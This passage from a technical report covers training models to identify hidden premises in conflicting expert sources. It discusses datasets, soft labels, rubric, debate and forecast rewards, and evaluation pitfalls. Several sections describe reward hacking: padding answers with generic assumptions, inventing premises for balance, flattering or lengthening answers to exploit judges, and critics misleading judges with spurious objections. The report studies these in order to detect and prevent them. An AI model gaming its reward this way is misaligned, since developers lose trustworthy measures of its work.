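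Both base models improved on all seven tasks. Ryu and colleagues ran significance tests only for the smaller model, and its gains were statistically significant on five tasks, all except those on convincing arguments and novel conclusions.

The fifth row, which uses ARCT's pairs of candidate premises, is the most relevant. The 4B base model's score rose from 86.54% to 90.77%, but most of that gain may not depend on reconstruction. Ryu and colleagues also trained the model on ordinary prose analyses of the same arguments, written by a larger model, and it scored 90.20%, a difference of two or three questions out of 444. However, the prose analyses lowered the 8B model's score on this task and the 4B model's scores on four of the other six tasks, so the structured format seems to help more consistently.

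The instruction-tuned models improved in 11 of 14 cases. The largest loss was on the legal task, where the 4B model fell from 65.42 to 61.75. That test has only 98 items, and the 4B base model's gain on it was uncertain by about seven points in either direction. The loss could therefore be due to chance, but it is still a reason to check a model's other abilities after this kind of training.

All seven tasks require a choice or a judgment, so they don't test whether a model can write good premises. In Ryu and colleagues' test on new arguments, 95.0% of their fine-tuned 8B model's reconstructions were valid, compared with 25.8% for the standard Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. But a judge model rated the standard model's reconstructions more faithful to the text in 64.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. The fine-tuned model may have learned the form of a reconstruction better than it learned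 to interpret arguments, and a synthesis depends more on interpretation.

### Which examples helped

Ryu and colleagues trained the 8B base model on different subsets of Arguinas to find out which parts mattered, and averaged its scores on four of the tasks.

- Including fallacious arguments, at 9.2% of the examples, lowered the average, so the main experiments left them out.
- Arguments written by people helped most. An even mix of human and model-written arguments was almost as good, while model-written arguments alone did worst.
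- Arguments of 290 words or more lowered the average, as did those with nine or more premises.
- The best share of hidden premises depended on the task. Examples with more than half their premises hidden worked best for ARCT, and examples with less than a third hidden worked best for the logic questions, which state most of their premises.

These results mostly suggest that training works best when the examples resemble the target task. The target tasks contained few fallacies, and only 10.8% of their arguments were long. Expert reports are long and sometimes wrong, so copying these choices for a synthesizer would be a mistake. A synthesizer also needs examples of errors, like analyst C's misplaced decimal point, to learn when not to look for a hidden premise.

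The quality of the reconstructions also mattered. GAAR's finished reconstructions helped more than those it produced before any faithfulness feedback, and more than those a large Qwen model produced from a single prompt.

More encouragingly, a model trained on Arguinas needed fewer examples of the target task. On the logic questions, it did about as well with 10% of the task's training set as a model not trained on Arguinas did with 25% or 50%. Good examples with conflicting sources will be expensive to produce, and training a synthesizer on single arguments first might reduce how many it needs.

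The experiment tested only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and a frontier model might gain less because it can already do more of this unaided. No model had to compare two sources that disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced every reconstruction, so a trained model may pick up Claude's tendencies. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that fine-tuning on text from several models preserves more variety in the output, which suggests running the engine on more than one model. Arguinas also gives only one reference answer for each argument.

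### Training on several good readings

*DeepA2* (Betz and Richardson, 2021) gives an example of a text with more than one legitimate reconstruction. The text argues that destroying human embryos is unethical because it is wrong to kill innocent human beings. One reconstruction adds the premise that an embryo is an innocent human being. Another adds that if killing innocent human beings is wrong, so is killing an embryo. Betz and Richardson call both legitimate, and their data format can store several reconstructions of one text. Training on only one of the two penalizes a model for writing the other, although the first reconstruction is more useful in a synthesis because it names something that a reader can dispute.

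Most evidence about training on several answers comes from classification, where annotators vote on a label. The usual practice is to train on the majority label and discard the minority votes. The alternative is to train on the spread of votes. If a share p of annotators say that a tweet contains an enthymeme, and the model gives this a probability q, the training loss is

L = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

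When three of five annotators say yes, using the majority label sets the target probability p to 1, and training pushes the model's predicted probability q towards 1. Using the spread of annotators' answers instead keeps p at 0.6. The loss is then lowest when q is also 0.6, so the model learns that the case is doubtful.

Pastor and Oostdijk compared the two methods on their tweets, using a statistical estimate of the spread that accounts for how each annotator tends to label. On the held-out tweets, macro-F1 rose from 0.647 to 0.676. The share of enthymemes detected rose from 60.8% to 70.6%, which is only about five more tweets. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, macro-F1 also rose, but the share of enthymemes detected fell from 67.1% to 64.8%. Pastor and Oostdijk changed the form of the loss at the same time and call the results preliminary.

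Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, ran a cleaner comparison on three datasets, though they tuned the training settings for each method separately. On one dataset, where 100 people judged whether each sentence follows from another, training on the spread of their judgments raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3%. Accuracy hardly changed on the other two, which cover politeness and images, but on all three the model's probabilities came closer to the annotators' votes. The benefit may grow with ambiguity. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports a further gain of 4.0 to 7.1 points from training on the spread for a set of ambiguous images, and a smaller effect for clearer ones. This makes the method attractive for hidden premises, since even trained annotators often disagree about them.

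Premises don't come from a fixed list of labels, however, so there are no votes to average. The nearest equivalent is to use each annotator's reconstruction as a separate training example with the same input. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison, again for classification, in which this approach and training on the spread of annotators' labels both beat more complicated methods. Singh and colleagues leave text-generating models to future work.

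A synthesizer trained on three explanations of analyst B's 4% as separate examples would learn to produce each of them some of the time, but any one reader would see only one, stated with full confidence. When the text leaves several readings open, it is probably better to put them all in one target answer. Separate examples make more sense when the readings differ only in wording or emphasis.

Some of the variation between annotators is also error. Pastor and Oostdijk distinguish genuine disagreement from inconsistency caused by the difficulty of the task. In one tweet, the writer sarcastically lists the choices left to people who refuse a Covid vaccine. One annotator supplied the conclusion that there is no real choice, and two saw no enthymeme. Both responses seem reasonable, but training on every annotation would also teach the model mistakes, such as a tired annotator's slips. Someone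 should therefore check each reading against the criteria for a hidden premise before it enters the training set.

At least some of the alternative readings should probably come from people, although having a model write them would be cheaper. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) reports mixed results for a related shortcut. On most of the datasets it compares, small models trained on human labels predicted disagreement better than large models without them, but the large models did better on two.

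### Building examples from conflicting sources

A training example for the whole task needs at least two sources that disagree, a premise that at most one of them states, and a target synthesis. Three methods could plausibly produce many such examples, but each is partly or wholly a proposal.

| Construction | Tried so far | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete premises that the sources state | Deletion from single student essays | Deletion from pairs of conflicting reports |
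| Write reports from known opposing premises | Single artificial arguments, and conflicting analyses made for research rather than training | Pairs of reports with a known crux |
| Use disputes whose authors later named the crux | Experts naming their cruxes for other purposes | Turning those disputes into training examples |

Deletion has been used the longest. Stahl, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, created 40,089 training examples from English learners' essays. They kept high-scoring essays and looked for sentences that were central to an argument and contributed to its quality. To avoid leaving obvious gaps, they deleted a sentence only if a language model predicted that the sentences on either side could plausibly be adjacent. A small model trained on these examples correctly identified whether a marked spot was missing a sentence 72% of the time, compared with 53% for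 always giving the more common answer.

For conflicting sources, one could take two reports that both state their discount rates, delete the rates and train the model to recover them. The model could instead learn to spot deletions from damaged text, such as "at this rate" with no rate before it, or from the positions where deletions are common. In the essay examples, deletions are slightly more common in the first sentence.

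The answer key can also be wrong. Stahl and colleagues hired readers to compare arguments before and after deletion, and only 61% had become less well supported. The other arguments apparently didn't need the deleted sentence, so it wasn't a hidden premise. The essays may also have had gaps before deletion, and a model that found one would be marked wrong for a correct answer. Pastor and Oostdijk object more generally that deletion doesn't produce natural enthymemes, since it removes claims that a writer thought worth stating.

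Writing reports from known premises avoids the doubt about the answer key, because the premises are set before the text is written. Betz and Richardson did this for single arguments, using a program that assembled a valid argument from logical patterns, then wrote it up with some premises missing and some irrelevant sentences added. These texts are artificial, though, and when Ryu and colleagues used them in place of Arguinas, the 4B base model's ARCT score rose by less than a point and the 8B model's fell by one point.

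Assigning each report a conclusion isn't enough. *Beyond Turing Test* (2024) had GPT-4 write investment analyses from company earnings calls, with instructions to be positive or negative about the share. A model with those instructions can give any supporting reasons, so nobody knows which premise produced the verdict.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) come closer to realistic disagreement in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They gave AI agents the same data and hypothesis and let each agent choose its own methods. Of the 4,946 analyses they collected, 3,303 passed an automated audit. The agents often reached opposite conclusions. The researchers also extracted the choices behind each analysis, such as which variables it controlled for. Their aim was to study the variation, but pairs of the agents' reports could become training examples if the reports left some of those choices unstated.

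Two analyses usually differ in several choices at once, so any one difference may not be a crux. Changing a single choice and rerunning the analysis is a substitution test on real data. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this test for cancer studies in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*. Their system flagged 55 of 579 findings as cases where changing a choice seriously affected the study's conclusions. Experts reviewed ten of these cases and found that nine did not show such an effect under a defensible alternative choice, while the tenth needed further review. Experts would need to check labels made this way before anyone trained a model on them.

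### A complete training example

This constructed example starts from two opposing premises. The generator's record, which the trained model never sees, contains the shared facts and one premise for each report:

In both reports, the reservoir can supply 30 million liters a day and the town uses 25 million. Report 1 depends on the premise that demand will keep growing by 1 million liters a day each year. Report 2 depends on the premise that it will grow by 0.2 million liters a day each year, because the town will build fewer homes. Demand in 20 years is 45 million liters a day under the first premise and 29 million under the second. Swapping the premises, as the substitution test requires, reverses both recommendations.

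The model's input is the question, the reader and the two reports:

Should the town build a second reservoir? Its policy is to build if demand will exceed supply within 20 years. The readers are town councillors. Both reports say that the reservoir can supply 30 million liters a day and that the town uses 25 million. Report 1 adds that daily demand has grown by 1 million liters a year for the past five years. It concludes that the reservoir will reach its limit in five years, so the town should build another. Report 2 concludes that the reservoir will be sufficient for the next 20 years, so the town should not build another.

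The target answer is:

> The town should build if daily demand will grow by an average of more than 0.25 million liters a year over the next 20 years (inferred). Both reports put supply at 30 million liters a day and current demand at 25 million (stated). Report 1 recommends building, and its five-year estimate implies that demand will keep growing by 1 million liters a year (inferred). Report 2 recommends against building, which makes sense only if growth slows to a quarter of that rate or less (inferred). It doesn't say why growth would slow. The town might build fewer homes, or people might use less water (supplied).

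The target leaves out the 0.2 million figure and doesn't present fewer homes as report 2's reason, because a reader couldn't learn either from report 2. Training on the generator's full record would reward the model for lucky guesses about what an author had in mind. The target should contain only what the text supports, plus possibilities labelled as the model's own.

The example also contains a shortcut. Only report 1 mentions past growth, so a model could learn that the crux is whatever only one report mentions. Other versions should mention growth in both reports or in neither, and add an irrelevant fact, such as the age of the pipes, to just one report. If every example has exactly one crux, the model will also learn to find exactly one.

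So the training set needs pairs with no crux. In one version, report 2 could misstate the supply as 50 million liters, and the target would correct it. In another, report 2 could forecast growth of 0.5 million a year and also recommend building, so that the reports differ on a premise but agree on what to do. *DREAM* (2026) describes ten pairs of reports that could serve as a model for the pairs with errors, though they were made for evaluation. Both reports in each pair were written from the same sources, but one contains planted flaws such as circular reasoning.

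A training set of this kind doesn't need to be enormous. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model in under an hour on 1,275 generated inputs with conflicting sources. Those conflicts were about facts and which source to prefer, and resolving them is much simpler than finding a hidden premise. The training examples used newspapers and individual people as sources, and the test used government bodies and social media. Holding out whole topics and kinds of report from training in the same way would make it harder for a model to succeed by memorizing patterns in the generated examples.

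Arguinas could supply more natural pairs, because it includes arguments for and against the same proposals, each with a reconstruction. For example, it has one argument that animal experiments are justified because they save human lives, and another that no medical gain can justify them. The crux, whether saving human lives can justify the harm to animals, is nearly explicit in their reconstructions. Someone would still have to confirm the crux and write the target synthesis.

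The third construction would use real disputes. One source could be the passages from Stern's review that recommend deep cuts in emissions, and the other could be Nordhaus's case for slower cuts. The answer key could include Nordhaus's later statement about the discount rate. These examples would be more complex than generated reports, but there are few of them. The person naming the crux is also often a party to the dispute, so the key should include the other side's account. Zenghelis, for instance, thought the damage estimates mattered too.

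A model can name the hidden premise from memory. Any capable model has been trained on text about Stern and Nordhaus and can name the discount rate without using the passages. Bertran and colleagues encountered this problem in their pilot runs, where some agents repeated published findings instead of analyzing the data. A simple check is to give the model only the names and the question. If it still names the crux, the example teaches recall. Changing the names and figures may help, but a model can recognize a famous argument without them, so obscure or very recent disputes are better material.

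## Rewarding the behaviour with reinforcement learning

There are many good ways to write a synthesis of analysts A and B. It could open with the 2.33% threshold or with the two recommendations. Reinforcement learning can reward either version, whereas fine-tuning on one target answer favors that answer. A common form of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt and favors those that score above the group's average.

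The scoring procedure only has to rank answers correctly, but the model will learn from wrong rankings as readily as from correct ones. Earning a high score without doing the task well is called reward hacking. Ryu and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning for argument reconstruction, but they leave this to future work because it first requires a reliable enough evaluator, and they call building one a key challenge.

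### A reward model for conflicting sources

A reward model is a model that scores another model's answers during training. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, built one that reads a question, the documents an agent retrieved and the agent's answer. It puts the answer through up to six checks:

| Check | What the answer must do | Label if it fails |
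|---|---|---|
| Citation | Cite an existing, relevant document for its core claim | 1 |
| Number of sources | Support the claim with at least two cited documents | 2 |
| Independence | Use documents whose evidence has separate origins, not two copies of one press release | 3 |
| Conflict | Acknowledge any substantive conflict among the documents | 4 |
| Use of evidence | Attribute each side of a conflict to its source or, if there is no conflict, summarize the agreement accurately | 5 |
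| Weighing (conflicts only) | Weigh the sources' authority, date and consistency, or explain why the evidence can't settle the matter | 6 |

The first check an answer fails determines its label, and an answer that passes every check gets a 7. An agent that blends conflicting documents into one conclusion gets a 4 and the verdict "conflict missed".

Checking only the final answer would miss these failures. Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant that had all passed such a check. A third cited several pages that shared one origin, and 12.5% ignored a conflict. Other failures were too rare to train on, so the researchers rewrote answers, and added documents where necessary, to create examples of every outcome.

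They then trained small Qwen3 models in two stages. They first fine-tuned the models on a larger model's reasoning, keeping only the cases in which it reached the right verdict, and then used reinforcement learning to reward right verdicts. On 1,160 test answers, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the right label 38.3% of the time before training, 54.7% after fine-tuning and 83.9% after both stages. Only one of the 22 untrained configurations they tested did better, with 86.6%, and it generated over six times as much text per judgment.

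Finally, they used this reward model to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from a fixed set of documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no part in that training, labeled 512 answers from before and after:

| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 186 | 42 | 123 | 63 | 53 | 20 | 25 |
| After | 20 | 4 | 172 | 110 | 123 | 33 | 50 |

The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, mostly because more answers passed the early checks. The number of answers that failed on citation fell from 186 to 20. The number that missed a conflict rose from 63 to 110, partly because more answers reached the conflict check. Among those that reached it, the share that missed a conflict fell only from 39% to 35%, and the share that passed every check stayed at about 16%. The answers that newly reached this check may have been harder cases, so the model may have improved more than these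 shares suggest.

As with the CONFLICTS benchmark, an answer can also pass without naming a hidden premise. If the reward model treated A's 1.4% rate as the core claim, a good synthesis could fail the second check, because only A's passage supports that rate. For disputes that depend on premises, the last check could instead require the answer to name the crux and say what follows from each position on it.

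### Rewards built from rubrics

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a judge model applies to an answer. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports. Their judge gives each criterion k a mark j of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is

S = Σ w_k j_k / (sum of the positive weights)

where w_k is the criterion's weight. A negative weight turns the criterion into a penalty.

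The rubrics in this system change during training. A model first searches the web and writes criteria for each question based on what it finds. As training proceeds, it compares the agent's latest answers and adds criteria that reward newly found strengths or penalize tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve citation scores. Shao and colleagues discard any added criterion on which all the answers score the same, because it can't help rank them.

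Across four benchmarks, the average score rose from 53.9 after fine-tuning to 65.6 after reinforcement learning. The benchmarks also use rubrics, so part of the gain may be skill at satisfying rubrics. Shorter runs started from 54.7 and reached 54.8 with one general rubric for every question, 55.6 with criteria written without a search, and 56.7 with criteria based on a search. In a separate comparison, letting the criteria evolve raised the score by as much as two points. A rubric for hidden premises should therefore probably name the crux of each example instead of asking whether the answer "surfaces hidden premises".

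Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual order in *DEEPRUBRIC* by gathering the evidence first, then writing both the question and its rubric from it. Their model matched or beat DR Tulu with about a thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning. The constructed reservoir reports allow something similar, since their crux is already known and can be used directly as a rubric criterion.

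Even a rubric that a judge applies well can reward the wrong qualities. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a strong judge. Three frontier models compared its answers with the original model's. When given the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for including something and only 8.6% was for getting facts right or leaving things out. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance contributed to the decline, though their evidence is correlational.

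### A sample rubric for analysts A and B

A rubric for this task therefore needs substantial penalties. The constructed one below has three rewards and two penalties, and scores two constructed outputs. The first output is:

> Analyst A recommends the project and analyst B opposes it. A believes future generations matter as much as people today, while B puts the present first. Their conclusions also depend on assumptions about growth, technology, politics and discounting.

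The second is:

> Analyst A values the benefit at $24.9 billion and recommends the project, while Analyst B values it at $2.0 billion and opposes it. These figures imply discount rates of about 1.4% and 4% a year. The project is worth its $10 billion cost only if the right rate is below about 2.33%. A also assumes that a project costing $10 billion should go ahead if its benefit is worth $24.9 billion.

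| Criterion | Weight | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attribution: gives each analyst's recommendation and present value | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Coverage of cruxes: identifies the discount rate as the crux and gives both implied rates | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Usable conclusion: gives the rate at which the recommendation changes | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Trivial premise: presents a restatement of an argument as one of its premises | −2 | 0 | −2 |
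| Invented premise: attributes to an analyst a premise that the passage doesn't support | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Score (total divided by 8) | | −0.38 | 0.75 |

The first output loses most of its points for its claim about what the analysts believe. Without that sentence, it would score 0.13. The second output would score a perfect 1 without its last sentence, the trivial conditional.

For actual training, it would be better to split criteria that contain "and". Mahmoud and colleagues examined cases where a judge had wrongly given credit, and in 36% of them the answer had met only some parts of a criterion.

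The rubric also has to change with the type of conflict. If analyst C's $52 billion is a misplaced decimal point, the answer should earn points for correcting it to $5.2 billion and lose points for attributing a 0.66% discount rate to C.

### Rewards from debates

In debate training, models argue against each other and the reward depends on which of them convinces a judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using questions about short stories. The debaters could read the stories, but the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the debaters' arguments and quotations. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent had no such effect.

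After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words, which probably helped the judge. Rebuttals seem to have mattered less, since the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading independently written cases for each side.

Later results are mixed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a model solve math problems while a copy of it, the critic, argued that the solutions were wrong and a weaker model judged. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. More usefully, accuracy held up as training continued, whereas without the critic the model learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell. This worked only with a limit on the length of the critic's arguments. Without one, the critic won almost every time by writing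 more. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

The choice of judge matters too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates between untrained debaters about unfamiliar scientific topics. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

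Debate rewards measure how well a position holds up against an opponent before a particular judge. These experiments all used questions with a right answer, but the dispute between A and B may not have one. A model rewarded for defending A would score higher by making 1.4% seem obvious than by pointing out that it is debatable. Neither side would have a reason to mention a premise they share, such as the $100 billion of damage.

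A critic of the synthesis would fit this task better than an advocate for each source, because the critic would win by exposing premises. One model would write the synthesis, and the other would earn a reward for showing that the synthesis had missed a crux or misattributed a premise. The judge would have to check each objection against the passages, whereas in Kenton and colleagues' experiment it ruled only on whether the final answer was correct.

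### Rewards from forecasts

Rewards can also be based on real events, which makes them harder to game than a judge model's score. For example, one model could write a synthesis of A's and B's forecasts about whether the project will open on schedule, and a second model could read it and make its own forecast. Once the opening date has passed, the reward could depend on the squared error of the second model's forecast. Alternatively, as in CruxBench, the reward could depend on how far a market price moves when a proposed crux is settled.

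The first version measures whether a synthesis helps a reader predict, but the signal is very noisy. Suppose the project has a 40% chance of opening on schedule, and a better synthesis moves the forecast from 50% to 40%. The squared error falls by 0.09 if the project opens late and rises by 0.11 if it opens on time. On average the better synthesis gains only 0.01, so it would take about 400 questions like this one to detect the improvement reliably. A synthesis that gave a good probability but no premises would score just as well.

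The bigger problem is that forecasts, like CruxBench, leave out premises about values and definitions, which no event can settle. A model trained only on forecasts would learn to favor factual premises, even when the experts differ over an ethical one. Many factual premises, such as how fast the economy will grow over the next century, also take too long to resolve.

Another weakness of value of information as a reward is that the most informative question is usually the original one in different words. "Will the opening ceremony take place on time?" is worth 0.97 bits to A because it would remove nearly all of A's uncertainty about the schedule. The question about government funding is a real crux but is worth only 0.05 bits to A. The first question is the forecasting equivalent of a trivial conditional, yet its reward would be almost twenty times as large. A judge model could reject such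 questions, but then the reward would again depend on a judge. Forecasts are probably more useful as an occasional check on factual cruxes than as the main reward.

### How models could game these rewards

The easiest way for a model to game the reward is to list the same assumptions every time. "Growth, technology, politics and discounting" would fit almost any dispute about climate policy, and a careless judge might accept that list as identifying the crux. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a close parallel, in which standard advice to consult a doctor satisfies a safety criterion without any real reasoning about safety. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each question's answers on a random subset of its criteria at every training step, which reduces the reward for template answers. That may not be enough here, since a long list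 could satisfy whichever criteria remain. A more direct check is to have the judge score the same list against a different pair of sources and subtract that score from the original one. A small penalty for each premise that isn't a crux would also help.

A model may also learn to give each side a hidden premise, inventing one where a source has none. A judge could easily reward this because equal treatment looks fair. Zhao and colleagues describe a check that would also work here. When all the support in a set of documents comes from one origin, no honest answer can earn more than a 3, so a higher label means that the reward model made a mistake or the agent gamed it. The equivalent for hidden premises is a set of source pairs in which at most one source relies on an unstated premise. If the model attributes a premise to each source in these pairs more often after training, the reward is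 teaching it to invent premises.

Vague cruxes are harder to penalize because they are never quite wrong. For example, "It depends on how one values the future" is true of A and B. In 21% of the wrongly credited cases that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, the answer matched only the broad topic of the criterion. In another 18%, the judge gave credit for a claim that the answer never stated. This second error is especially serious here because the model's task is to make hidden premises explicit.

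One test is to show a second model only the sentence that states the crux and ask whether the project should go ahead at a discount rate of 2%, and then at 3%. From "Only if the right rate is below about 2.33%", the model can answer yes at 2% and no at 3%, but it can't answer either question from the vague version. This test fits the principles in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) of preferring verifiable criteria and showing the judge only the context it needs. For a crux with no number, the test could be to ask the second model what each source would conclude if the premise were false.

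Finally, a model can learn wording that raises its score from the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and length among the known tricks, and introduces a testbed that plants biases in a judge to study how models learn to exploit them. Here, a phrase such as "the key hidden premise is" might earn credit whatever follows it. Reward models can also learn such biases from their training data. In an early version of Zhao and colleagues' data, about 81% of the answers that weighed sources badly also used emphatic language. A reward model could have learned to penalize the tone instead of the reasoning, so the researchers rewrote the examples in neutral language.

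A second judge from a different developer can catch some of the credit that the training judge gives wrongly. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Three frontier models all rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had started to credit, and this share rose to 65% during training. When the training judge was a stronger model, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Arnesen and colleagues found that debaters that did well with their training judge also tended to do well with another judge (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation was 0.51 for models trained without an opponent.

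Running several frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric. In all four main runs, it stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of when the frontier models' scores peaked, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. It can't reveal gaps in the rubric, such as a missing penalty for padding. To find such gaps, someone has to compare the answers without using the rubric.

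## Testing whether the surfaced premises are right

A model can score well on its training rubric and still attribute the wrong premises to its sources. Detecting this error requires evidence about the correct premises that doesn't come from the reward. Five kinds could help, but none is enough alone.

| Source of truth | What a good result shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated references | The model finds premises that careful people also found | That those people were right, or that their list was complete |
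| Deletion test | The model can recover a premise that the source once stated | That it can find what writers naturally leave out |
| Substitution test | The conclusion turns on the premise | That the source relies on the premise |
| The source's author | The attribution is fair | That the author knows everything the argument needs |
| Readers | The synthesis helps people decide | That it describes the sources accurately |

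Checks that use references or deletions are cheap enough to run on every new version of a model. Checks that rely on authors or readers cost more, so it makes sense to save them for a small sample before release.

### A near-human score that came from word cues

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), in which a model picks one of two candidate premises, is a reason to be cautious about the first kind of evidence. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, built it from readers' comments on New York Times debates. One commenter argued that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defense and instinct. Crowd workers first wrote a premise, "most house cats don't face enemies," that would make this reason support the opposite conclusion. They then changed the premise as little as possible to fit the commenter's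 conclusion, which gave "most house cats face enemies."

This design is close to a search for cruxes, because swapping the premises reverses the conclusion. But the dataset leaves out arguments that no plausible premise would reverse. The premises are also the crowd workers' guesses about what the commenters had in mind.

The 5,000 comments yielded 1,970 items. When 173 people answered ten questions each, they were right 79.8% of the time on average, and those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%. The best model at the time got 56.0%, where guessing would get 50%.

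Two years later, BERT, a language model from Google, reached 77%. Niven and Kao (2019) were suspicious of this result in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, because the task seems to require knowledge of the world that nobody had given the model. They trained BERT on the candidate premises alone, without the reason or the conclusion. With no argument to complete, BERT still got as much as 71% right. Its best score rose to 75% when only the reason was added back, and to 73% with only the conclusion.

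BERT was using word cues. In 64% of the items, only one of the two premises contained "not", and that premise was the right one 61% of the time. Other common words were weaker cues.

Niven and Kao repaired the test by adding a second copy of each item with the conclusion negated and the answer swapped. In one item, the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly needs the premise that other search engines don't redirect to Google. In its copy, the claim that Google is a harmful monopoly needs the premise that they all do. Any word that predicts the right answer in one copy therefore predicts the wrong answer in the other. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average to 50%. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested several models on the repaired set without fine-tuning, and the best scored 59.9%.

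Models now do as well as trained people on the original items. In *ArgBench*, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.908 (macro-F1) with four examples in its prompt and 0.865 with none. Ryu and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored 91% to 93%. With no examples in its prompt, Llama had little chance to pick up the cues during the test, but it may have seen the items in training, since they have been public for years. The fine-tuned models were trained on ARCT, so they could have learned the cues. Scores for current models on the repaired set are hard to find. They would probably be high, but that is a guess.

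Formatting can also distort a score. Llama's score fell from 0.865 to 0.549 when it was prompted to think step by step. *ArgBench* reports that the model sometimes didn't follow the required answer format with this prompt, so the drop may have little to do with its grasp of premises.

A test of syntheses needs the same two checks that revealed BERT's shortcuts. The first is to remove the sources and measure how often the model still names the right crux. The second is to include mirrored items. Suppose analysts A and B keep their discount rates, but the project costs $1 billion instead of $10 billion. Both now recommend it, because its benefits exceed its cost at any discount rate below about 4.7%. A model that has learned to answer "the discount rate" whenever it sees a present value will get this item wrong, because the analysts no longer disagree about the project.

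### Scoring a list against a reference

Suppose annotators have agreed on five premises for a pair of reports. The model lists eight, of which four match. Precision, the share of listed premises that match, is 4/8, or 0.50. Recall, the share of reference premises that the model found, is 4/5, or 0.80. The usual way to combine them is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives about 0.62. The table shows what happens if the model changes its list.

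| List | Premises | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Padded with 8 generic premises | 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Padded with 12, one of which matches | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Cut to the 4 matches | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Cut to 1 match | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Recall alone would rank the list of twenty first. Precision alone would rate a single safe premise as highly as the list of four. F1 handles both problems, but it treats all premises as equally important, so a model that missed only the discount rate would score the same as one that missed only a minor premise about construction. Weighting the reference premises by importance fixes this. If the discount rate, which is the crux, has a weight of 0.6 and the other four premises have 0.1 each, recall is 0.4 for the model that missed the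 discount rate and 0.9 for the model that missed the construction premise.

Precision also assumes that the reference is complete, which it rarely is. Calvo Figueras and Agerri's benchmark of critical questions had more than 20 reference questions for each text, yet about 35% of the questions from two models matched none of them. Most of the unmatched questions weren't useful, but almost 10% were. They later added 1,326 hand-labeled questions from a competition to the references. The same approach would work for premises, with a person reviewing the unmatched ones, adding the good ones to the reference and rescoring every model.

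Premises are also hard to count. *A Comparative Study on Collecting High-Quality Implicit Reasonings at a Large-scale* (2021) points out that annotators who write connecting premises freely vary in how many they use as well as in their wording. One annotator can write as three premises what another writes as one, so a model's precision can change even when the content of its premises doesn't. It helps to let several of the model's premises jointly match one reference premise and to count them as one.

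The matcher has to be a language model or a measure of similarity in meaning, because word overlap would miss most paraphrases. Calvo Figueras and Agerri compared both with a person who did the same matching. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the person at a kappa of 0.57, and a sentence-similarity measure at 0.40. Feng and Hunter's results on ARCT showed that logic solvers are a poor substitute.

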